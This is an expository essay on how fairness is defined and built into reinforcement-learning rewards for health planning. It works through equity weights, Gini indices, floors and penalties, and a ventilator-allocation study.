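*Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* describes equality as a continuum that includes both equal treatment and equal results. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, give exact definitions for learned policies. A policy has *action fairness* if people who are alike except for their group have the same chance of each action. It has *outcome fairness* if they can expect the same result. With s and s′ for two groups, x for everything else on record, a for the action and R for the result that matters to the people affected, the conditions are

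π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)  and  E^π[R | s, x] = E^π[R | s′, x]

Treating groups equally may not produce equal results, because they can respond differently to the same action. In the invented calling example, a call raised a lapsed mother's chance of returning from 0.1 to 0.4 if she had her own phone, but only to 0.2 if she shared one. Suppose there are 100 lapsed mothers in each group and enough staff for 100 calls.

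| Calls to mothers with own phone / shared phone | Own phone: expected to return | Shared phone: expected to return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 / 50 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 25 / 75 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |

Splitting the calls evenly is fair in how it treats the two groups, but ten more mothers return from the group with their own phones than from the group who share one. To equalise the results, health workers have to call the mothers who share a phone three times as often, and five fewer mothers return overall than with an even split.

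Bian and colleagues prove that, with two groups and two possible actions, a policy can be fair in both senses only if neither group does better than the other under both actions, and that there is then essentially only one such policy. Here the two groups do equally well without a call, so the policy that is fair in both senses is to call nobody.

In Bian and colleagues' tests on real data, the outcome gap left by equal treatment varied. They used Belgian car insurance records for 18,276 customers to train rules that classed drivers as low or high risk. A rule trained for action fairness alone had an action gap of 0.00 between women and men but an outcome gap of 0.40, while a rule trained for outcome fairness cut the outcome gap to 0.06. Part of the gap was built in, because the records had no premiums and they simulated them with a formula that charged men and women differently. In data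 on 335 students and an entrepreneurship programme, the rule trained for action fairness had an outcome gap of 0.02, as small as that of the rule trained for outcome fairness. Neither case involves health or a series of decisions, but the results suggest that a planner should measure how each group responds before deciding whether equal treatment is enough.

There is still a case for equal treatment when results differ, partly because a service controls whom it calls much more directly than who recovers. *Can health justice be measured?* links measures of access to the liberal egalitarian view, developed by John Rawls and extended to health by Norman Daniels, that institutions owe everyone a fair opportunity. On this view, a group that is never offered care has a complaint even if it would have benefited less than others.

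Measures of equal treatment can mislead if they use the wrong denominator. An early version of the reward in *Scaling the Queue* compared the shares of complaints that officials escalated in two groups. The corrected version divides escalations by each group's estimated housing need. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 homes in need of repair, but residents file 800 complaints in one and 400 in the other. If officials act on half the complaints in each, the early version shows no gap, although 40 per cent of the homes in need get help in one district and 20 per cent in the other. A health service makes the same mistake if it divides by clinic visits instead of illness. Estimates of need can also be wrong, but using them doesn't automatically reward a service for being hard to reach.

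### Keeping track of fairness over time

If health workers call only group A in odd weeks and only group B in even weeks, their calls look completely unfair within any one week but perfectly fair over a fortnight. FAReL, Cimpean and colleagues' framework, deals with this by extending the Markov decision process. The extended model identifies the individuals and groups that each decision affects, and can include a *feedback signal*, such as whether an action turned out to be correct. After each step, the program calculates its fairness measures from the history of states, actions, rewards and feedback, and treats each measure as a reward between −1 and 0.

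Some fairness measures can be calculated from the actions alone. *Statistical parity*, for example, is minus the difference between two groups' chances of getting the favourable action, such as a call. *Equal opportunity* makes the same comparison only among people for whom that action was the right one, so it also depends on feedback. This feedback is often incomplete. For example, a health service may never learn whether a mother it didn't call would have benefited.

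Comparing everyone with everyone over the whole history would take too long, so FAReL uses a sliding window of recent decisions or gives older decisions less weight. Cimpean and colleagues point out that fairness over a long window doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it, or vice versa. For a health planner, the right window length probably depends on how long people can wait without harm. Reminder calls can even out over several months, but intensive care places need a shorter window.

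FAReL also distinguishes fairness between groups from fairness between individuals, which requires similar people to get similar treatment. A policy can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 mothers, and 80 in A but only 20 in B need a call. Calling only the mothers who need it treats similar mothers alike but produces call rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Calling 50 in each group equalises the rates, but at least 30 mothers in A miss a call they need and at least 30 in B get an unnecessary one.

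In a simulation of hiring based on the Belgian population, Cimpean and colleagues found that policies trained only to hire good staff scored almost perfectly on every measure of fairness between men and women, but lower on individual fairness. Policies trained for equal hiring rates also did badly on one of the two individual measures. One of these measures compared each applicant's treatment with that of the five most similar applicants, and the other compared the chances of being hired across all pairs of applicants. Policies that did well on one tended to do poorly on the other. A planner who wants both group and individual fairness therefore has to include both as objectives, or at least check the one left out.

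A good fairness score is also weak evidence that the underlying reward is unbiased. When Cimpean and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for men to the hiring reward, the trained policies scored higher on individual fairness than policies trained without the bonus.

All of these measures describe how a policy treats people within some period. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) calls this short-term fairness and contrasts it with long-term fairness, which requires the groups to end up with the same distribution of characteristics. A bank can use different thresholds to make its loan decisions fair to two groups and still leave the gap between their credit scores unchanged. Similarly, a health service can treat rich and poor patients equally every week while the gap in their life expectancy stays the same.

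### Equal gains or equal health

A planner who wants equal results still has to decide whether to equalise what people gain from a programme or the health they end up with. The Gini index can measure either. For n groups of equal size with values x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

or half the average difference between two groups, as a share of the mean. Suppose five income groups can expect 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 healthy years of life, from poorest to richest. Three possible programmes each add 11 years in total when we sum the averages of the five groups.

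| Programme | Gains, poorest first | Final health | Gini index of gains | Gini index of final health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | – | 0.067 |
| Favours the poor | 5, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 55, 58, 62, 66, 70 | 0.436 | 0.049 |
| Favours the rich | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 50, 56, 62, 68, 75 | 0.436 | 0.080 |
| Equal gains | 2.2 each | 52.2, 57.2, 62.2, 67.2, 72.2 | 0 | 0.064 |

The programme that favours the poor and the one that favours the rich have the same Gini index of gains, because the formula doesn't depend on which group gets which gain. But the first reduces inequality in final health and the second increases it. An algorithm trained to lower the Gini index of gains would be rewarded more for equal gains than for either programme, and would receive the same reward for both programmes.

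Some researchers measure equity by comparing gains. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates how language models could have managed travel between US states during COVID-19. Its equity score is 1 minus the Gini index of the states' improvements. In a test with five states, Mississippi and Texas, whose actual controls had been looser, improved by 33 to 64 per cent, while infections in Arizona and Virginia, which had been stricter, fell by about 10 per cent. This score treats that pattern as inequitable, even if the states that improved most simply had the most room to improve.

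The input to the index can matter even more. *Network-Based Multi-Layer Model Using Machine Learning for Optimal Vaccine Prioritization* (Ohemeng and Afful, 2026) defines fairness as 1 minus the Gini index of vaccination, where each person scores 1 if vaccinated and 0 if not. If k people out of N get the vaccine, the Gini index is (N − k)/N and the fairness score is k/N, the share of people vaccinated. With 100 doses for 1,000 people, the score is 0.1 whether the doses go to the 100 richest people or to 100 people chosen at random. The paper then combines this score with infections and cost in a weighted sum and minimises the result, so as written, a higher weight on fairness favours vaccinating fewer people. Reversing the sign of the fairness term would fix that, but the score would still measure only coverage.

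Surveys suggest that the public is divided over whether to equalise health gains or final health. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2009), in *Equality of what in health?*, asked people to rank health programmes that differed in both. Most favoured equal final health, particularly between social classes, but a sizeable minority favoured equal gains, particularly between the sexes. The support for equal gains between the sexes fits the unease about a fair innings rule that favours men.

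In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, Meulman, Rotteveel and colleagues (2026) asked 614 Dutch adults to choose between interventions for 10,000 patients, half with lower and half with higher incomes. Respondents preferred to split the benefit evenly. An intervention that gave the lower-income half three-quarters of the benefit had to produce about 14,300 more healthy years, or lower the annual insurance premium by about €40, to be as attractive as an even split. Respondents disliked interventions that favoured the higher-income half far more than those that favoured the lower-income half. The preference for an even split is striking because the richest fifth of the Dutch population can expect 21.4 more years in good health than the poorest fifth. However, the options listed each half's share of the gains but not its starting health, which may have led respondents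 to focus on gains.

If the aim is to reduce health inequality, the reward has to use final health, because equal gains leave the 20-year gap between the richest and poorest groups unchanged. Equal gains make more sense for a planner who thinks every patient has the same claim on the service, whatever her health so far.

### Closing a gap by harming the better off

Using final health creates a different problem, because the Gini index can improve when people only become less healthy. If the richest group's healthy years fall from 70 to 65 and nothing else changes, the index falls from 0.067 to 0.054. If every group falls to 50, it reaches 0. Parfit called this the *levelling-down objection*. He argued that if equality is good in itself, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even though it would not help the blind, a conclusion many people find absurd.

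One reply is that equality is only one value among several, so someone can accept that levelling down removes an unfairness and still oppose it because the loss of health is much worse. Voorhoeve (2019), in *Why health-related inequalities matter and which ones do*, gives two reasons to care about gaps: some result from unchosen bad luck, and some undermine people's standing as equal citizens. *The ideal of equal health revisited* reports almost unanimous agreement in the normative literature that strict equality of health is unattainable and unattractive.

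The priority view avoids the objection. As *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* explains, what matters on this view is how badly off a person is in absolute terms, rather than relative to others. Harming the rich therefore does no good in any respect.

Both replies imply that a planner should never train a policy on a gap alone. Someone who values equality would add health itself as an objective, while someone who holds the priority view would drop the gap and give more weight to gains at low levels of health. Adding health does not rule out levelling down, because if the weight on the gap is large enough, a policy can still score higher by narrowing the gap even when everyone's health gets worse.

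In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) work out which weights are safe for a reward with three parts: the decision-maker's benefit, such as a lender's profit (weighted by λ_D); the sum of two groups' "qualification", such as credit scores (λ_Q); and the reduction in the cumulative gap between the groups (λ_F). In a health programme, the decision-maker's benefit could be money saved and the qualification could be health.

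Their main result is that if λ_Q = λ_F, the worse-off group does no worse than it would under the policy that is best for the decision-maker alone. The reason is a piece of arithmetic. For any two numbers A and B,

(A + B) − |A − B| = 2 × min(A, B)

so with equal weights, the total and the gap together measure only the health of whichever group has less. The decision-maker's favourite policy already has the highest possible benefit to the decision-maker. Training can therefore replace it only with a policy whose lower group does at least as well.

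The better-off group has less protection. Blandin and Kash write that any loss to it will come with a gain for the worse-off group, but this fails when policies tie. Health of 70 and 50 scores 120 − 20 = 100, and health of 50 and 50 scores 100 − 0 = 100, so if both policies save the same money, the program may choose the one that levels down. Setting λ_Q a little higher breaks the tie but removes the guarantee for the worse-off group. With λ_Q = 1.1 and λ_F = 1, the score is 0.1 × A + 2.1 × B when A is better off, so a gain of more than 21 years for A would outweigh a loss of one year for B.

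Chance weakens the guarantee further. The proof uses the gap between the groups' expected totals, but the reward as written uses the gap in each run. Suppose a policy gives the two groups either 10 and 0 or 0 and 12, with equal probability. The groups average 5 and 6, but the total minus the gap is 0 in every run. A policy that always gives each group 1 scores 2, so the program would select it if the savings were equal, even though the worse-off group's average falls from 5 to 1. This problem should matter less in large populations, where much of the chance variation between individuals cancels out.

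Blandin and Kash tested their reward on a simulated lender that makes two loan decisions in a row, under three sets of assumptions about how loans affect credit scores. They compared it with a rule that maximises profit while keeping the groups' credit scores close among qualified applicants. That rule lowered both groups' average scores in all three cases. In the first case, it did so partly by making bad decisions about the better-off group until its scores fell to the other group's level. With all three weights equal, their reward raised both groups' scores in every case, with slightly lower profit.

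If the decision-maker's benefit is money saved, the "no harm" guarantee compares each policy with the one that saves the most money, which could be far worse than the care people get now. The proofs also cover only two groups. Blandin and Kash extend the reward to more groups, but they offer numerical illustrations instead of a guarantee.

### Weights hidden in units and timing

The no-harm result also requires the total and the gap to be in the same unit. Suppose a planner normalises them to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing the total by 200 and the gap by 20. A year of gap then counts ten times as much as a year of health. Health of 70 and 50 scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, while health of 55 and 49 scores 0.52 − 0.3 = 0.22, so the program would choose the policy that makes both groups worse off, even though λ_Q and λ_F still look equal.

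Normalising group rewards can also change which group the planner favours. Policy P gives groups A and B gains of 12 and 2, and policy R gives them 3 and 10, so P has the higher sum, 14 against 13. If the planner divides each group's gain by the most it gets under any of the four policies, P scores 12/12 + 2/10 = 1.2 and R scores 3/12 + 10/10 = 1.25. A healthy year for B now counts 1.2 times as much as one for A, only because the best policy for B achieves less. Rescaling can change the ranking when the objectives are added together, but it never changes which policies dominate which, so the Pareto front contains the same policies.

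The effect of a fairness weight also depends on the fairness measure. Across the three programmes for five income groups, the Gini index varies by 0.436 for gains but by only 0.031 for final health. A weight that makes equality of gains the main influence on a policy could therefore have almost no effect when applied to equality of final health.

Some designers deliberately rescale each group's rewards. *EQPO* (2025), a method for training models to answer clinical questions, divides each group's reward by the product of its average reward and the square root of its number of cases. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another and both start with the same average reward, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1 per cent to 9 per cent. If two groups are the same size but one has half the average reward, that group gets twice the weight. Using such a formula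 is a judgement about whose errors matter most. It may well be fair, but a health service that adopts the formula should disclose that judgement.

Discounting also changes the weight each group receives when groups benefit at different times. Suppose group A gains 5 healthy years now and group B gains 6 in ten years' time. At the 3.5 per cent annual rate that NICE uses, B's gain counts as only 4.25 years. A fairness reward based on the discounted figures would treat B as having gained less and direct more help to it, even though B gains more healthy years.

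Fairness and health rewards can also arrive at different times. A planner can measure the gap in calls between two groups at once, but the health benefit may take ten weeks to appear. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, that benefit counts for 0.35 of its value, so giving the two rewards equal weights in effect makes fairness in calls almost three times as important. Multiplying the health reward by 2.9 would correct this, but only if the benefit took ten weeks in both groups.

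## Weighted sums, minimum guarantees and penalties

Once a planner has put the rewards into comparable units, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results. This is *linear scalarisation*. With weights w₁ to w_d on d objectives, a policy with value vector V scores

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d

As *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, ordinary reinforcement learning can optimise this score if the program combines the rewards at each step. Suppose 120 mothers in one group and 45 in another listen this week, and the weights are 1 and 2. The week's reward is then 120 + 2 × 45 = 210. Adding up these weekly numbers gives the same result as weighting each group's long-run total:

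E[ w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + … ] = w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … ]

Most other rules don't have this property. Suppose group A gains 5 healthy years in the first week and group B gains 5 in the second. The smaller total is 5, but the smaller gain in each week is 0, so a program that adds up weekly minimums gets 0. Ordinary algorithms use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the reward now and the discounted value of the next state. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that non-linear rules don't satisfy the additivity this equation relies on.

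### From group weights to equity weights

When the objectives are group averages, equal weights give each member of a smaller group more influence on the total. Suppose A had 9,000 members and B had 1,000, and the objectives were healthy years per 100 members. One more healthy year would raise B's figure by 0.1 and A's by 0.011, so with equal weights a year for a member of B would count nine times as much. In general, a year for a member of group g counts in proportion to w_g / n_g, where w_g is the group's weight and n_g is its size. A planner who wants every healthy year to count equally must set weights proportional to group size.

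A planner may also want a healthy year to count for more when it goes to someone worse off. Health economists call the extra factor an *equity weight*. Conventional cost-effectiveness analysis has no such weight because, as *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* notes, it values everyone's health gains equally. In distributional cost-effectiveness analysis, analysts estimate how each option changes each social group's health, then consider how much total health is worth giving up for a more equal distribution.

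Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2016), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, demonstrate the method on bowel cancer screening in England. The National Health Service posts a test kit to people aged 60 to 74. By their estimates, 73 per cent of women in the least deprived areas use it, but only 38 per cent of men in the most deprived areas with many residents from the Indian subcontinent. They compared a £3.50 reminder for everyone with a £7 reminder sent only to people in deprived areas or areas with many such residents. They subtracted the health the money could have produced elsewhere, assuming £20,000 would produce one QALY. The general reminder produced about 1,000 more QALYs per million people, while the targeted one left less inequality.

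Choosing between them requires a figure for how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. One common measure is ε, the inequality aversion parameter of the economist Anthony Atkinson. At ε = 0 only total health counts. For small gains, the equity weight on the worse-off group, relative to the better-off one, is

(health of the better-off group / health of the worse-off group)^ε

Asaria and colleagues found that the targeted reminder became the better choice once ε exceeded about 8, and they cite an estimate of 10.95 for the English public. Fixed weights are accurate enough here because screening changes average health by only a few hundredths of a year. A programme that closed much of the gap would need weights that fall as the gap narrows.

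### How much weight the public gives

Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, asked Americans to choose between two programmes seven times. Programme A always gave the richest fifth seven more healthy years and the poorest fifth three. Programme B always gave the richest fifth three, while the poorest fifth's gain started at eight and fell by one with each question, ending at two. The median respondent chose B until it gave the poorest fifth three years, which implies that a healthy year for the poorest fifth is worth six to seven times as much as one for the richest. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* reports the same range, and Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, in *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States*, found a weight of 6.7.

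The agreement is weaker than it looks. Only 440 of the 965 people in Shimamoto and colleagues' survey gave answers consistent enough to use. Of these, 132 chose A every time and 154 chose B every time, even in the last question, where B was worse than A for both the rich and the poor. No positive weights can explain that last choice. Some of the 154 may be strict egalitarians, but others may have clicked the same button throughout. Among the 104 people who spent longest on the questionnaire, the median answer implied a weight of only about 2.5. However, Slejko and colleagues screened their respondents more intensively and still found a high weight, without the same polarisation.

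The answers also depend on which groups the survey compares. In Australia, *Aversion to income, ethnic, and geographic related health inequality* (Boujaoude, Dalziel and colleagues, 2024) found that 88 per cent of respondents were averse to health inequality between income groups, but 74 per cent to inequality between places. *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) asked 1,101 Dutch adults about anonymous groups and income groups, since people may care about a health gap partly because it is linked to poverty. A planner therefore can't assume that a weight estimated for the poor also suits an ethnic minority or a remote region.

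A planner also cannot apply the same value of ε to different measures of health and expect the same priorities. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* shows that, at ε = 10, the weight on the most deprived group is 4.79 under a graded quality-of-life measure and 21.69 under one that only records whether people are in good health. These weights imply that the best-off group is about 17 per cent healthier than the most deprived group under the first measure and about 36 per cent healthier under the second. The weights differ much more than the health ratios because the formula raises those ratios, about 1.17 and 1.36, to the tenth power.

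Some analysts use much lower values. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* reports that earlier literature suggested an ε of 0.5 to 3 for the United States. With the healthy lifetimes that Shimamoto and colleagues assumed, 58 years for the poorest fifth and 72 for the richest, that range gives weights of only 1.1 to 1.9. The size of the weight matters because giving priority to equality means accepting more illness and death overall, as *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* points out.

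Most of this disagreement, however, does not affect the choice among P, Q and R. If a healthy year for B counts e times as much as one for A, P scores 12 + 2e and R scores 3 + 10e, so R wins whenever e is above 1.125, as it is with weights of both 2.5 and 7. If members of A can expect 70 healthy years and members of B 60, as in the earlier example, any ε above about 0.76 is enough for R to win.

### Why no weights select Q

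No choice of weights makes Q the best policy, even though no other policy dominates it. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, P scores 2 + 10w, R scores 10 − 7w and Q always scores 6.

| Weight on A | P (12, 2) | Q (6, 6) | R (3, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.00 | 6 | 8.60 |
| 0.4 | 6.00 | 6 | 7.20 |
| 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 6.71 | 6 | 6.71 |
| 0.8 | 10.00 | 6 | 4.40 |

Q comes closest to P and R at a weight of 8/17, where those two tie, but it still scores 0.71 less than they do. On a graph with A's gain on one axis and B's on the other, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At Q's gain of 6 for A, that line is at 7.33 for B, so Q would have to give B at least 7.33 for any weights to select it.

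Searching more finely over weights doesn't help. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 sets of weights on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine can take longer to reach more valuable treasure. The weighted sums did not find solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms that weighted sums can miss undominated policies if each policy must be deterministic, but not if the planner may randomise, for example between P and R.

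A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in outcomes. Moving the weight on A from 0.48 to 0.46 switches the best policy from P to R and cuts A's gain from 12 to 3. A planner who wants A to gain slightly less than it does under P cannot achieve this by adjusting the weights.

### Floors, caps and the price of a guarantee

A planner can instead guarantee each group a minimum and maximise total health among the policies that meet it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*:

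maximise V_total(π), subject to V_g(π) ≥ f for every group g

where f is the floor. A floor of 5 healthy years per 100 members rules out P, which gives B only 2, and R, which gives A only 3. Q and S both pass, and Q has the higher total. In fact, any floor above 3 and up to 6 selects Q. A floor of 3 selects R, and a floor of 2 selects P.

A cap on the gap between the groups can also select Q. The gap is 10 under P, 7 under R and 0 under Q, so any cap below 7 rules out both P and R. But a cap can lead to levelling down. If P and R were the only programmes on offer, a cap of 5 would force the service to run neither, whereas a floor of 2 would still allow P. Researchers studying Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, have also capped the harm a policy may do to each group.

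The usual way to train a policy under a floor is to give the guarantee a price, called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written λ. With a floor for B alone, the program maximises

V_total(π) + λ × (V_B(π) − f)

For any fixed λ, this is another weighted sum, so an ordinary algorithm can optimize it. Much like the regulator in Eaton and colleagues' method, the program raises λ after each round if B is below the floor. If B is above it, the program lowers λ, but never below 0.

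In the earlier example of 100 calls divided between two groups of lapsed mothers, λ is how much the total number of returning mothers falls when the guarantee rises by one. A call adds 0.3 to the chance of returning for a mother with her own phone and 0.1 for a mother who shares one. An even split of the calls is just enough to guarantee that 15 mothers in the shared-phone group return. Raising the guarantee to 16 means moving ten more calls to that group, so one more mother returns there and three fewer return in the other group. The total falls by two, so λ = 2.

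When λ = 2, a mother who shares a phone counts once in the total and twice more through λ, so a call to her is worth 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as a call to a mother with her own phone. Below λ = 2, the program sends every call to mothers with their own phones, and above it, every call goes to mothers who share. During training, it switches between these extremes, and only the average over many rounds is close to the 50 calls that the guarantee requires.

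The same thing happens with P, Q and R. A floor of 5 selects Q, but each round of training uses a weighted sum, and no weighted sum selects Q, so the program alternates between P and R, neither of which meets the floor. A planner who needs a single policy should therefore keep a list of candidates and check each one directly against the floor.

A *penalty* is a multiplier that the planner fixes in advance, so the level of protection it provides is known only after training. With a guarantee, the planner sets the level of protection and training finds the multiplier. A guarantee is usually easier to explain to the people it protects, but a penalty is easier to train and always produces a policy, even when the desired level of protection is impossible.

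### When no policy meets the floor

Suppose the planner wants at least 20 mothers in each phone group to return. Reaching 20 in the shared-phone group would take all 100 calls, and then only 10 mothers would return in the other group. The highest minimum that both groups can meet is 17.5.

A program that adjusts a multiplier for each group will keep raising both multipliers without limit. If it uses the same step size for both, it ends up making, on average, 70 calls to mothers who share a phone and 30 to the rest. About 17 mothers then return in the shared-phone group and 19 in the other, so the shared-phone group misses the floor by three times as much. A different step size would give a different split. Nobody has judged either split fair, so a planner who sees the multipliers climbing should stop and reconsider the problem. The planner could lower the floor to 17.5, hire more staff, or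 add an action such as home visits that works better for mothers without their own phones.

Poor data can make an achievable guarantee look impossible. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, study a program that must keep the gap between groups under a cap while it is still learning how they respond. The program compares an optimistic estimate for one group with a pessimistic estimate for the other, and accepts a policy only if this exaggerated gap is under the cap. For instance, if each group's gain under Q were known only to be between 4 and 8, the exaggerated gap would be 4, so Q would pass a cap of 5 but fail a cap of 3, even though the true gap is 0.

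When no policy passes by a wide enough margin, the program runs a policy already known to be fair and collects more data. Song and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the program never exceeds the cap during training. But their proof assumes that a fair policy exists and that the program has it from the start. A lottery for calls might not qualify, because the cap applies to results and the shared-phone group would still do worse.

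### A fairness penalty in an epidemic

Jia and colleagues apply a penalty to an epidemic in three regions with upper, middle and lower incomes. On each of 180 days, the planner chooses a vaccination rate and a lockdown intensity for each region. The disease spreads faster in the lower-income region and kills more of the people it infects. The planner tries to minimise the cost of these measures plus

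Σⱼ wⱼ(Iⱼ + Dⱼ) + η × (largest gap in I + D between two regions)

where I and D are the shares of a region's people who are infected and dead. The weights w represent economic output and are 2, 1 and 2/3, from the richest region to the poorest. To choose each day's measures, the algorithm simulates 1,000 random futures and favours the changes in vaccination and lockdown that led to low costs.

With η = 0, the policy gives priority to vaccinating the upper-income region. As η rises, vaccination shifts to the lower-income region, where infections and deaths fall. At η = 0.01, Jia and colleagues report a 20 per cent improvement in fairness at almost no extra cost, and costs rise only slowly up to η = 0.05.

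This is encouraging, but much of the unfairness comes from the planner's own weights. Without the penalty, an infection or death in the richest region counts three times as much as one in the poorest, the reverse of what equity weights are meant to do. When the richest region has the smallest burden and the poorest has the largest, even the highest penalty tested (η = 0.08) only changes their weights from 2 and 0.67 to 1.92 and 0.75. Giving each region the same weight would be a better starting point for measuring the cost of fairness. The reported cost also combines lost output with the cost of vaccination and lockdowns, so it doesn't show whether greater fairness reduces or increases total deaths.

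The model also leaves out infection between regions. In a real epidemic, vaccinating people in crowded poorer areas would also protect their contacts elsewhere, so the model probably understates the benefit of vaccinating them.

### Rationing ventilators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023; published in 2025 by the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI) combines a weighted sum, strict limits and a fairness penalty. Its program decides each day which intensive-care patients get a ventilator when there are too few. Doctors have already prescribed one for every patient in the model.

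The state records each patient's condition and whether she is already on a ventilator. Li and colleagues use 38 features, including vital signs, age, other illnesses and the components of SOFA, a score of organ failure. The state also includes separate running totals of patients and ventilated patients for the Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups. An action marks each bed as ventilated or not, under two strict rules. The hospital can't use more than C ventilators, and it can't take one away from a patient who still needs it. The program excludes actions that break these rules, so the rules need no weights.

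A patient who doesn't get a ventilator dies at once in the main model. One who does follows the course of a real patient in the hospital records. Li and colleagues print a plus sign before the fairness term but call it a penalty, so the reward for a day should be

survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − λ × D

with λ = 1,000. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ethnic mix of arrivals and that of ventilated patients. If group k makes up a share p_k of arrivals and q_k of ventilated patients, then D = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), which is 0 when every group gets ventilators at the same rate. Suppose there are two groups that each make up half of arrivals. If they make up 60 and 40 per cent of ventilated patients, D is 0.020 and the day's penalty is 20, as much as the difference between ten survivors and ten deaths. At 51 and 49 per cent, the penalty is only 0.2.

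The study deducts 0.1 a day for each ventilator. With its daily discount factor of 0.95, a patient who is certain to survive after more than about three weeks on a ventilator scores worse than a patient who is refused one and dies. White patients in the data averaged 4.3 days on a ventilator, compared with 5.9 for Black patients and 6.5 for Hispanic patients. A policy that favours short stays can treat more people with the same machines, but it will tend to favour White patients unless something offsets this.

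A *Q-network* is a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action. An ordinary Q-network would need one output for every possible allocation, and 100 beds have 2¹⁰⁰ possible allocations. Li and colleagues instead use a *transformer*, the type of network behind language models, and treat each patient as one item in a set. The network estimates each patient's value with and without a ventilator, taking the other patients into account. The value of an allocation is the sum of the patients' values under it. The program then gives the free ventilators to the new patients with the largest difference between the two values. In small simulated hospitals, this design did about as well as an ordinary Q-network when there were up to 12 beds, and better when there were 14 to 18. At 20 beds, the ordinary network had over a billion parameters and did not fit in memory.

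The data cover 11,773 admissions to Northwestern Medicine hospitals in the United States between March 2020 and January 2023. All these patients had actually received ventilators, so the shortage is simulated. Li and colleagues trained on 5,455 admissions, used 1,047 to choose settings, and tested on the 5,271 most recent. They trained a separate network for each capacity from 1 to 85 ventilators. These are the results with 40, when about half the ventilators needed at peak demand are missing:

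| Rule | Survival (%) | Black patients ventilated (%) | White patients ventilated (%) | Lowest group rate as % of highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| SOFA score (New York) | 80.9 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 92.4 |
| Several principles (Maryland, Pennsylvania) | 82.0 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 90.7 |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 86.9 |
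| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 95.2 |

Survival is scaled so that 0 is the number who live when nobody gets a ventilator and 100 is the number who live when everyone does. The last column covers all four groups. The Maryland and Pennsylvania protocols combine the SOFA score with other illnesses and age.

Without the penalty, the learned policy saved more lives than any state protocol but had a gap of 12 percentage points between Black and White patients. The penalty cut this gap to about 3 points, and survival rose slightly. The rise is a little suspicious, because a penalty can't raise the best possible score on the other rewards. The network trained without it had probably not found the best policy, or had found one that carried over less well to the test patients. Li and colleagues conclude that fairness did not compromise survival. That is true at the penalty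 they report, but they tried a range and reported the one beyond which survival begins to fall. At λ = 1,000,000, training favored equal rates and gave survival little weight.

The advantage over existing protocols doesn't depend on practising with patients. A version trained only on simulated decisions by the several-principles protocol did about as well, with 85.3 per cent survival. Another, trained only on data from the first three months of the pandemic, reached 83.7 per cent. But all the data came from one health system, so it is unclear how well the results would transfer to another.

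Li and colleagues also dropped the rule against taking ventilators away and let the program reassign them every day. Survival with the fairness penalty rose from 85.4 to 90.5 per cent, so at this level of shortage, guaranteeing that nobody loses a ventilator lowers survival by about 5 percentage points. Some people will think the guarantee is worth that loss, because withdrawing a ventilator from one patient to save another seems worse than never providing it. New York's state protocol allows reassignment based on SOFA scores, while Maryland's has no mechanism for it.

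### Who would die without a ventilator

Li and colleagues assumed that every patient without a ventilator dies, then tested this assumption by lowering the probability of death in steps. The learned policy's lead over the several-principles protocol fell from 2.1 points when death was certain to 1.6 points at a probability of 0.5 and 0.2 points at 0.1, so it depends heavily on the assumption. The figures for certain death match the experiment with daily reassignment and not the main results, where the lead was 3.4 points, so the test apparently doesn't cover the rule against withdrawal.

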